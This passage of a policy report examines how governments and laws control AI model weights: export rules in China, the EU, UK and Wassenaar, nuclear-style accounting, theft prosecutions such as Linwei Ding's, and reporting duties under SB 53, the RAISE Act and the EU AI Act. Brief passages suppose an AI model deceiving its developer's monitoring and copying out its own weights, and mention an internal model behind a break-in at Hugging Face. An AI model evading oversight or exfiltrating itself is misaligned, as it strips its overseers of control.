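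### Manus and the movement of staff

China has also used other powers to keep AI companies and their people under its control. In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, reportedly for more than $2 billion. The company had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore earlier that year. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

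Manus had built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing was mainly trying to keep engineers and know-how rather than valuable model weights. The Commission relied on its power to review foreign investment, not on the technology catalogue. Under the interim registration rule, a company must now report when a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of listed Chinese technology. This would alert officials to a similar sale before it closed, if the technology was still in China.

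China's controls on travel are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Travel restrictions are tempting because export licensing does little to stop researchers from sharing valuable techniques they remember. But the restrictions also make working in China less attractive to the people the government most wants to keep.

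### The EU

Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items from the EU. Under it, sending software or technology outside the EU by email or any other electronic means counts as an export, and so does making it available online to people outside the EU. An engineer in Paris who gives a colleague in Brazil a download link to a listed technology therefore needs permission, just as they would to mail it on a drive. Transfers between EU countries need no permission, except for a short list of especially sensitive items.

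The EU's export control list does not include AI model weights. The EU added quantum computers and more chipmaking equipment in 2025, but no AI models. To add weights, it would first have to decide how to classify them. The regulation defines software as a collection of programs and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use goods, and a file of learned numbers does not fit either definition well. A new entry could name weights explicitly, as the American entry did.

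An unlisted item can still need a licence if the exporter knows, or the authorities say, that it may serve chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A similar rule covers exports to countries under an arms embargo, but only for items that will go into weapons or help to make them. That rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model that a foreign army would use for planning or translation. EU member states can add national controls on public-security grounds, so France could require a licence to export model weights before the EU as a whole did.

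The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A German company can normally show weights to a Chinese employee in Berlin without an export licence, although it may need permission to give a visitor from outside the EU technical help with weapons-related uses. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to secure their models but does not regulate where the weights may go.

### The UK

Under the UK's Export Control Order 2008, exporters need a licence to send listed technology electronically to someone abroad or to carry it out of the country on a laptop. The UK has added its own entries for quantum computers and advanced chips, but none for model weights.

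British officials have a wider power over unlisted items than EU rules provide. Since 2022 they have been able to tell an exporter that it needs a licence for anything that may go to the military, police or security forces of an embargoed country, which for this purpose includes China. The power resembles the is-informed letter that the US government used against Anthropic. Officials could apply it to a planned sale of model weights to a Chinese military laboratory if they heard about the sale in time.

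The UK can also block transfers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which covers the purchase or licensing of sensitive assets as well as the purchase of whole companies. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could use the same power to block a licensing deal for model weights. As with China's decision on Manus, officials have to judge each deal individually.

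### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most of the EU and UK lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996. Its members include the United States, Russia, Japan, India and almost every EU country, but not China. They keep one list of weapons and one of dual-use items, and they tell one another about some of the exports they refuse. Each government writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. The arrangement is not a treaty and cannot stop a shipment.

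A member that wants a new entry proposes it to a group of technical experts, who negotiate the wording during the year. The members then adopt changes at a meeting in December, but only if no member objects. The process was slow even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Since then, Russia has been able to block controls that other members want partly to restrain Russia.

Another difficulty is that controls on software can take years to settle and bring into force. In 2013 the members added tools for operating "intrusion software", meaning programs that secretly break into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording also covered tools they used to find and report weaknesses. The members narrowed it in 2017, and the United States brought its version into force only in 2022. By the measures described earlier, a frontier model keeps its lead over open-weight models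 for only a small fraction of those nine years.

A threshold could cover new models without members having to name each one. Members would still have to agree on what to count, update the threshold as training became more efficient, and decide how to treat published weights, since Wassenaar's lists generally exempt technology and software in the public domain. The United States is also unlikely to sponsor a threshold, because it has just repealed its own entry.

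From 2024 the UK, the United States and several other like-minded countries adopted nearly identical export controls on quantum computers without waiting for consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement. They could do the same for unpublished model weights above a common threshold. This would cover most of the leading closed models, but not the Chinese ones.

### Proposals for a wider agreement

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that superintelligence might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This body would inspect the largest AI projects and could set their security requirements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, instead assumes that states are rivals. It proposes that they keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as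 they do with materials for weapons of mass destruction, while deterring each other from seeking a dangerous lead in AI.

Governments have agreed on much less. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. They could use the channel to warn each other that a criminal group had taken a model. China also promises easier technology exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the organization may do more to spread AI technology than to contain it.

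The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The custody and export of model weights are not among them. A duty to disclose incidents could cover the theft of weights if the negotiators wrote it that way.

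An agreement aimed at criminals and terrorists seems more achievable than one aimed at spies. The United States and China would both suffer if a gang got a model that can attack power grids, and the Chinese ministry gave much the same reason for its draft. But each would like to have the other's best models, and states seldom promise to give up espionage. The two countries could more easily agree on minimum security for the most dangerous models and on prompt warnings after a theft.

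### The comparison with nuclear material

The IAEA checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. A state with a full safeguards agreement first lists its nuclear material, and inspectors then verify the list. AI developers could likewise declare each protected model and the location of every copy. Inspectors could compare a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with the one on record to confirm that the file is the declared model.

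A false nuclear declaration is hard to sustain because making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant. Inspectors can look for these in satellite images and test dust for traces of plutonium production. An undeclared copy of an AI model is harder to detect because making one takes only a storage drive.

The comparison fails most clearly at measurement. Plant operators record everything that enters and leaves, and periodically measure what they have. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

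missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105 left. If it measures 104.2, then 0.8 kilograms are missing, and inspectors ask whether measurement error could explain the difference. The IAEA uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount of plutonium from which someone could make a first bomb.

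Suppose a company starts with ten copies of a model, makes three more and deletes two. It then counts eleven, so the sum comes to zero. If an employee has also copied the file onto a private drive, the company still counts eleven and the sum is still zero. More accurate counting would not reveal the theft, because copying the file does not reduce the company's stock.

Seals are less useful for AI models than for nuclear material. An intact seal on a container of plutonium is good evidence that the plutonium is still inside, while one on a server shows only that nobody has opened the case, and the weights could still have been copied out over the network. Inspectors would also have to monitor every connection, and the company would have to trust them not to become another route for leaks.

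The last difficulty is that inspections may come too late. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium within about a month, because turning it into a weapon takes time, which other governments can use to respond. A thief with suitable servers may have a stolen model running before the inspectors' next visit, and can make more copies. Inspectors searching for the stolen model would have no radiation to detect, and encrypted weights look like any other encrypted data.

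Chips are better suited to this kind of accounting because they are physical objects, a stolen chip is missing from its owner's stock, and large data centres are hard to hide. An agreement could limit the number of chips available for training new frontier models or for running a stolen model on a national scale. It would do much less against small-scale use, which takes few chips.

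## Criminal law on stealing AI models and the prosecutions so far

Taking a closed model's weights without permission is a crime in the United States whether or not the export rules require a licence for them. Prosecutors can charge theft of trade secrets, or economic espionage if the thief meant to help a foreign government. They can add computer intrusion if someone broke into a system, and more serious offences if the weights contain defence secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of trade secret theft and economic espionage, but in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. No publicly known prosecution has concerned the weights of a leading company's closed model.

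### Theft of trade secrets and economic espionage

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this definition well. If a company left copies on staff laptops, however, defence lawyers could argue that its measures were not reasonable.

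For theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the defendant:

- knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret without permission
- intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically
- intended or knew that this would harm the owner

The secret must also relate to a product or service that the owner uses or intends to use in interstate or foreign commerce. Congress widened this condition in 2012, after an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs. The court reasoned that the software did not meet the earlier condition because the bank neither sold it nor intended to. Under the old wording, a thief might have escaped conviction for taking a model that a company kept for its own research.

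The economic benefit requirement could still complicate an unusual prosecution. Someone who posted a model's weights online out of principle might argue that they didn't intend anyone to profit. Prosecutors would reply that companies downloading the weights would obviously profit from them.

Economic espionage has a different test of intent. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the defendant must have intended or known that the actions would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A company can be an instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors it. Both offences include attempts and conspiracies, so a defendant can be guilty even if the secret never reaches anyone.

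### Computer intrusion

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation, or by exceeding authorised access. The Act is easier to apply to an outside hacker than to an insider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to look up a number plate had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for this purpose.

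An engineer with permission to open the weight file is in much the same position, but one who breaks into an enclave holding the weights that is closed to them commits the offence. A company that limits access to the weights therefore also widens the range of charges its staff could face.

None of these laws can punish an AI model that copies its own weights. Prosecutors would need a human defendant with the required intent, such as an attacker who had manipulated the model.

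### Classified and defence information

The Espionage Act of 1917 covers information "relating to the national defense". Courts read that phrase broadly but generally require the government to have kept the information closely held, which excludes most commercial weights. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos is a harder case. The original weights were hardly a defence secret, but if the laboratory trained the model further on weapons data, the new weights could reveal some of that data.

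Another law applies to government employees and contractors who take classified material to an unauthorised place and intend to keep it there. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a foreign buyer was involved, and the maximum sentence is five years.

### The UK's National Security Act

The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it an offence to take, copy or disclose a trade secret without authorisation if there is a link to a foreign power. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the conduct was unauthorised. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant either intended to benefit a foreign power, or acted on behalf of one and knew or ought to have known it. A more serious offence covers information that the state restricts to protect the UK's safety or interests.

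The words "ought to have known" make it easier to convict someone who took a spy's money without asking questions. They are less useful against an employee who steals secrets for a private business, because that employee isn't acting for a state. The UK has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, so prosecutors might have to charge the employee with fraud by abuse of position, which carries up to ten years in prison.

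| Offence | Proof of a foreign link | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| US theft of trade secrets | None | 10 years |
| US economic espionage | Intent or knowledge that a foreign state will benefit | 15 years |
| US computer intrusion to obtain information | None | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain or the information is worth over $5,000 |
| US gathering or mishandling of defence information | None, if it could injure the United States | 10 years |
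| US delivery of defence information to a foreign state | Delivery or attempted delivery | Life, or death in some cases |
| UK theft of trade secrets for a foreign power | Acting for a foreign power or intending to benefit one | 14 years |
| UK obtaining or disclosure of protected information | The same | Life |

The American figures are for a first offence and a single count. Individuals can also be fined up to $250,000 for theft of trade secrets and $5 million for economic espionage. Export violations carry separate penalties.

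### The case of Linwei Ding

Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 to spring 2023 he uploaded confidential documents to his personal cloud account. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They could help someone build the machines to train and run models, but the seven categories of trade secret in the charges did not include model weights.

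Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of them as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

Google discovered the copying late. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. It then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. When it searched his past network activity, it found the earlier uploads, the last of them more than seven months old. Ding had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and federal agents searched his home on 6 January.

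On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Sources disagree on the fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

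The theft counts alone carried a combined maximum of 70 years. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and The Wire China (2026) reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the secrets to anybody. Both points probably help explain the short sentence.

Other engineers have received sentences ranging from a few months to several years. A former Broadcom engineer got eight months for taking secrets about networking chips. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for taking a self-driving car secret from Google, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The Justice Department also reported that Chenguang Gong got 46 months for taking missile-detection technology developed for the US government.

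### Why the espionage convictions failed

According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025), Chhabria ruled before the trial that the law requires neither a state sponsor nor actual disclosure of the secrets, so prosecutors did not have to prove that China had directed Ding. He also held that a benefit to a foreign government can be strategic or reputational. But the law does require proof of what the defendant intended or knew.

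The main problem was that the copying behind the theft charges ended in spring 2023, while most of the prosecutors' evidence about the Chinese state dated from that autumn. Ding applied then for a government talent programme in Shanghai and planned to work with two state-controlled entities. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer Ding's earlier intent from these later contacts, Courthouse News reported.

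Ding had also downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023. Prosecutors might have got further if they had charged this as a separate theft, committed after the contacts began, but Chhabria said they had not presented it to the jury that way.

It might still have failed. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only that he hoped to "make money off the Chinese government". Selling a service to a city government can benefit that government, but a jury needs evidence that the defendant intended or knew that the theft itself would benefit it.

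Prosecutors have succeeded where the evidence was stronger. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*, Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric, sought partners and money for his businesses from Chinese government bodies and universities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage but not on several other counts, and he was sentenced to 24 months. In *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit found the evidence of intent sufficient and agreed with Chhabria that the crime does not require a state sponsor.

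A competent intelligence service would try to leave less evidence than that. It could approach an engineer through a private company or an investor, and keep any record of its role in a country where American investigators cannot demand documents. American agencies might know about the link from intercepted messages but refuse to reveal them in open court. The engineer may not even know who is paying. In such a case, prosecutors would do well to include theft charges, which do not depend on the buyer's identity and were the ones that survived against Ding.

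### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. On 30 September 2026 the company's staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The device was wrapped in toilet paper and its contents were encrypted, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

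Prosecutors allege that Alfozan planted the recorder. They say security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. They also say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

According to *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026), Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. According to OpenAI, nothing it has found shows that Alfozan stole customers' data or the company's code.

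Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage or theft of trade secrets. The recording offence is simpler to prove because it covers attempts and does not depend on what anybody said in the room. Prosecutors also do not have to prove that there was a foreign buyer, so they can avoid the question of intent on which the espionage case against Ding failed.

### No confirmed theft of a leading company's closed weights

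As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading AI company's closed weights. Bengio and colleagues also found no publicly confirmed case when they looked in December 2025. Neither the LLaMA leak, which followed Meta's release of the files to researchers, nor the distillation that US agencies alleged in September 2026 was such a theft.

Intruders have got into leading companies in other ways, such as the breach of Microsoft's email systems that Bengio and colleagues cite. Ding took technical documents, and the recorder at OpenAI could have captured research plans. These cases fit the view that know-how is harder to contain than weights, but they are too few to show which target thieves prefer. A company that discovers a theft of weights may also keep quiet to protect its reputation or a police investigation.

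### What chip smuggling suggests

The closest export enforcement cases involve AI chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

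Smuggled chips are easier to detect than smuggled model weights. Someone has to order the chips, store them and fill in shipping papers, and a customs officer who opens the crate can recognise a server. A drive with encrypted weights looks like any other drive, and weights sent over the internet don't go through customs.

Chip smugglers also have to make repeated shipments, which raises their risk of discovery. If each shipment has a 10% chance of being discovered, a smuggler who sends 20 has an 88% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Someone sending a model's weights takes that 10% risk only once, because the buyer can then copy them freely. Smugglers seem to have got many chips into China even though chips leave a trail. Border enforcement is likely to be even less effective against weights, and since November 2026 many such transfers no longer need a licence.

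A closer comparison is the theft of hacking tools by Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight "zero-day exploits", which are ways to attack software weaknesses that have no fix. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) connects the theft to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that advertises such tools to customers including the Russian government. Williams pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets rather than economic espionage. His thefts continued for about three years, although his employer's whole business depended on keeping such tools secret.

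### How far criminal law deters

Prison is a real threat to someone who wants to keep living in the United States, such as an engineer in California who could lose both a career and a family. Even a short sentence like Ding's can end a career, though it may seem minor to someone offered several million dollars.

The threat of prison is much weaker for someone who plans to leave the country. Suppose half of the thieves who stay go to prison, for four years on average. A thief who stays can then expect two years. A thief who reaches China before the employer notices anything can expect almost none, because China does not extradite its own citizens, and doubling the maximum sentence would make no difference. Detecting the theft quickly matters more than the length of the sentence. Google found Ding's uploads months late, but still a few days before his flight. A fugitive still risks arrest when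 returning to the United States or visiting a country that might extradite them.

Prosecutors also normally have only five years to bring trade-secret charges, and a skilled intruder may stay undiscovered for longer than that.

American trade-secret law applies to a theft from abroad if any part of it took place in the United States. Prosecutors can therefore charge foreign hackers and intelligence officers, but can't have them arrested while they stay in their home countries. Suspects are occasionally caught when they travel. In 2018, Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had sought jet-engine secrets. An American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, and he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

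State-owned companies are hard to prosecute too. American prosecutors charged China's Pangang Group in 2012 over the theft of a DuPont process for making white pigment. The company spent years disputing whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons and whether it had a state's immunity. The trial began on 7 July 2026, and prosecutors dropped the case for good six days later without giving a reason, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). They had succeeded against Walter Liew, the California engineer who sold Pangang the process. A jury convicted him in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison.

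Prosecutors had more success with the telecommunications company Huawei. *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026) reported that a jury convicted the company in November 2026 of conspiring to steal trade secrets and evade sanctions on Iran. The jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, which carried the heaviest penalties, according to *Huawei rejects US conviction for trade secret theft and fraud* (EconoTimes, 2026). Huawei plans to appeal. The risk of losing money and customers after a conviction can deter a company, but not a spy agency, which has no sales to lose.

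The United States has started to sanction people and companies that its courts cannot easily reach. Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, the government can impose sanctions for significant thefts of trade secrets without holding a trial. It first used the act in February 2026, against Operation Zero and its owner, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). In October it sanctioned Ding's start-up and four investment entities, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The Beijing venture firm MiraclePlus had given the start-up its first funding. China strongly opposed the sanctions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

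Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and business partners, so they may make private investors more careful about whom they fund. Sanctions would do little to deter a military laboratory that wants a model for its own use.

Criminal law can make it harder for a state to steal a model if the plan depends on an insider. The state must find someone with access who is willing to risk prison or permanent exile, and each person it approaches may go to the police. The state avoids this difficulty if its hackers can take the weights over a network from their own country.

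## Legal duties on those who hold advanced models

Criminal law punishes people who steal model weights, but usually not a company whose poor security allowed the theft. Other laws now put duties on companies that develop the most capable models. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since August 2026. Neither state requires a developer to report a theft of weights unless the theft has led to death or injury. The EU's code of practice calls for a report within five days, whether or not the theft has hurt anyone. The US Congress has also told the Pentagon to set security standards for the AI it buys.

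### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer is "large", and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law does not define "unreleased". The natural reading includes the weights of a closed model that is already on sale, because customers can use the model but the developer has not released its weights. A company could argue that the word covers only models it has not yet launched.

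The law sets no minimum level of security. It requires a company to follow the plan it publishes, however weak or strict, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little. The company may omit details that would help an attacker from the published version, as long as it explains the omission where it can and keeps the full version for five years. Outsiders can still compare the published plans, and a company that misleads the public about following its own plan breaks the law.

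Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

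An incident is also reportable, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An incident in which a model tricked its developer's monitoring and copied out its own weights might therefore be reportable at once, while the same act by an engineer would not be reportable until someone was hurt.

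Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for failing to do so.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to manage these risks. A company may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the attorney general that it is not following its published plan for securing weights. This protection may matter more than the fines, because an outsider is unlikely to discover that a company has neglected its internal security.

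### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators first took a stricter approach to theft. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that they passed in 2025, published by the New York State Senate, listed the theft, inadvertent release or "escape" of a frontier model's weights among reportable incidents. An incident was reportable even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

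Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed the replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement of death or injury. Descriptions of the RAISE Act based on the 2025 text are therefore now wrong about theft.

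New York kept a shorter deadline than California, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both states. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes "in detail" how they secure unreleased weights.

Reports go to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with DIGIT, and those that are privately held must name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first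 violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

DIGIT can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could try to use this power to make companies report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone, but they would object that legislators had deliberately removed that duty. California's emergency office has no such broad power.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no such express limit. The difference matters little for leading American models, which have users in both states. Federal opposition is a bigger uncertainty. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the RAISE Act and SB 53 could be prime targets.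 An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so developers have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

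Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum is €900 million, far more than the American penalties. MLex (2026) reported that by early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act.

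"Adequately" is vague, so much of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies do not have to sign it, and Meta refused to, but the Commission accepts following it as a way to show compliance. Signatories must specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these have to include insiders. The expected measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the model's weights
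- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit
- monitoring of access, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- limits on who can enter the sites, with regular inspections

To guard against insider threats, ASIS International lists background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. It also lists isolated test environments, which reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A company may use other measures that achieve the same goals, and it does not have to apply this part of the Code to a model less capable than one anybody can download. BIS's 2025 rule had a similar exemption, based on the number of operations used in training.

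The Code's deadlines for a first report depend on the kind of incident. According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory has two days if its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code expressly counts exfiltration of model weights as such a breach. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

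A company that has not signed the Code could argue that the theft of a file is not a "serious incident", because the Act defines these by their harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. The Commission could answer that losing a secret that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce is serious harm to property. That answer seems reasonable, but stating the duty to report such thefts in the Act itself would be safer.

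Unreleased models are a more serious problem because, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, adds that the Act exempts testing before that point. The model chiefly responsible for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in anyway. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

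The Code is wider, because signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life and the security measures specifically cover unreleased weights. But if the Act does not apply to a model before launch, the Commission may have trouble fining a company that breaks this commitment for unreleased models, whose theft would do the most damage.

### Security rules in US defence contracts

In December 2025 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year. Section 1513, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The law firm Freshfields quotes the requirement for "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices". The department must weigh the measures' costs against their benefits.

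The department then has to write the framework into its procurement rules and its contractor cybersecurity certification programme. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework will cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. A data-centre company that only stores a model for the Pentagon could therefore have security duties that neither state law imposes on it.

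Section 1513 instructs the department, and a contractor's duties will depend on the finished framework and the clauses in its contract. Section 1512 separately required a security review of the department's own AI systems, with a report to Congress due by 31 August 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

An older clause already requires many defence contractors to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. The clause would not normally cover a theft of ordinary commercial weights from a separate system. A contractor that breaks the rules can lose its contracts, and one that lies about its security can owe the government three times the damage.

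| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | US defence contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Older clause now; AI rules once they are in contracts |
| Who has duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Contractors, including hosts |
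| Protection of weights | Large developers publish and follow their own plan | The same, in more detail | Adequate security; specific measures in the Code | Standards to come from the section 1513 framework |
| Theft that injures nobody | No report | No report | Report within 5 days under the Code | Report within 72 hours if defence information is affected |
| Theft that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | As above |
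| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office | Defense Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Loss of contracts, and triple damages for false claims |

### One theft under all four sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU's Code, sells a closed model in Europe and works for the Pentagon. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its security staff confirm that an intruder copied the model's weights four weeks earlier from a commercial system that held no defence information. As far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

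The company has to send one notice, to the EU's AI Office, by Saturday 6 March. It does not have to notify California, New York or the Pentagon. If the intruder had also reached a system holding defence information, the company would have had to tell the Pentagon by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March.

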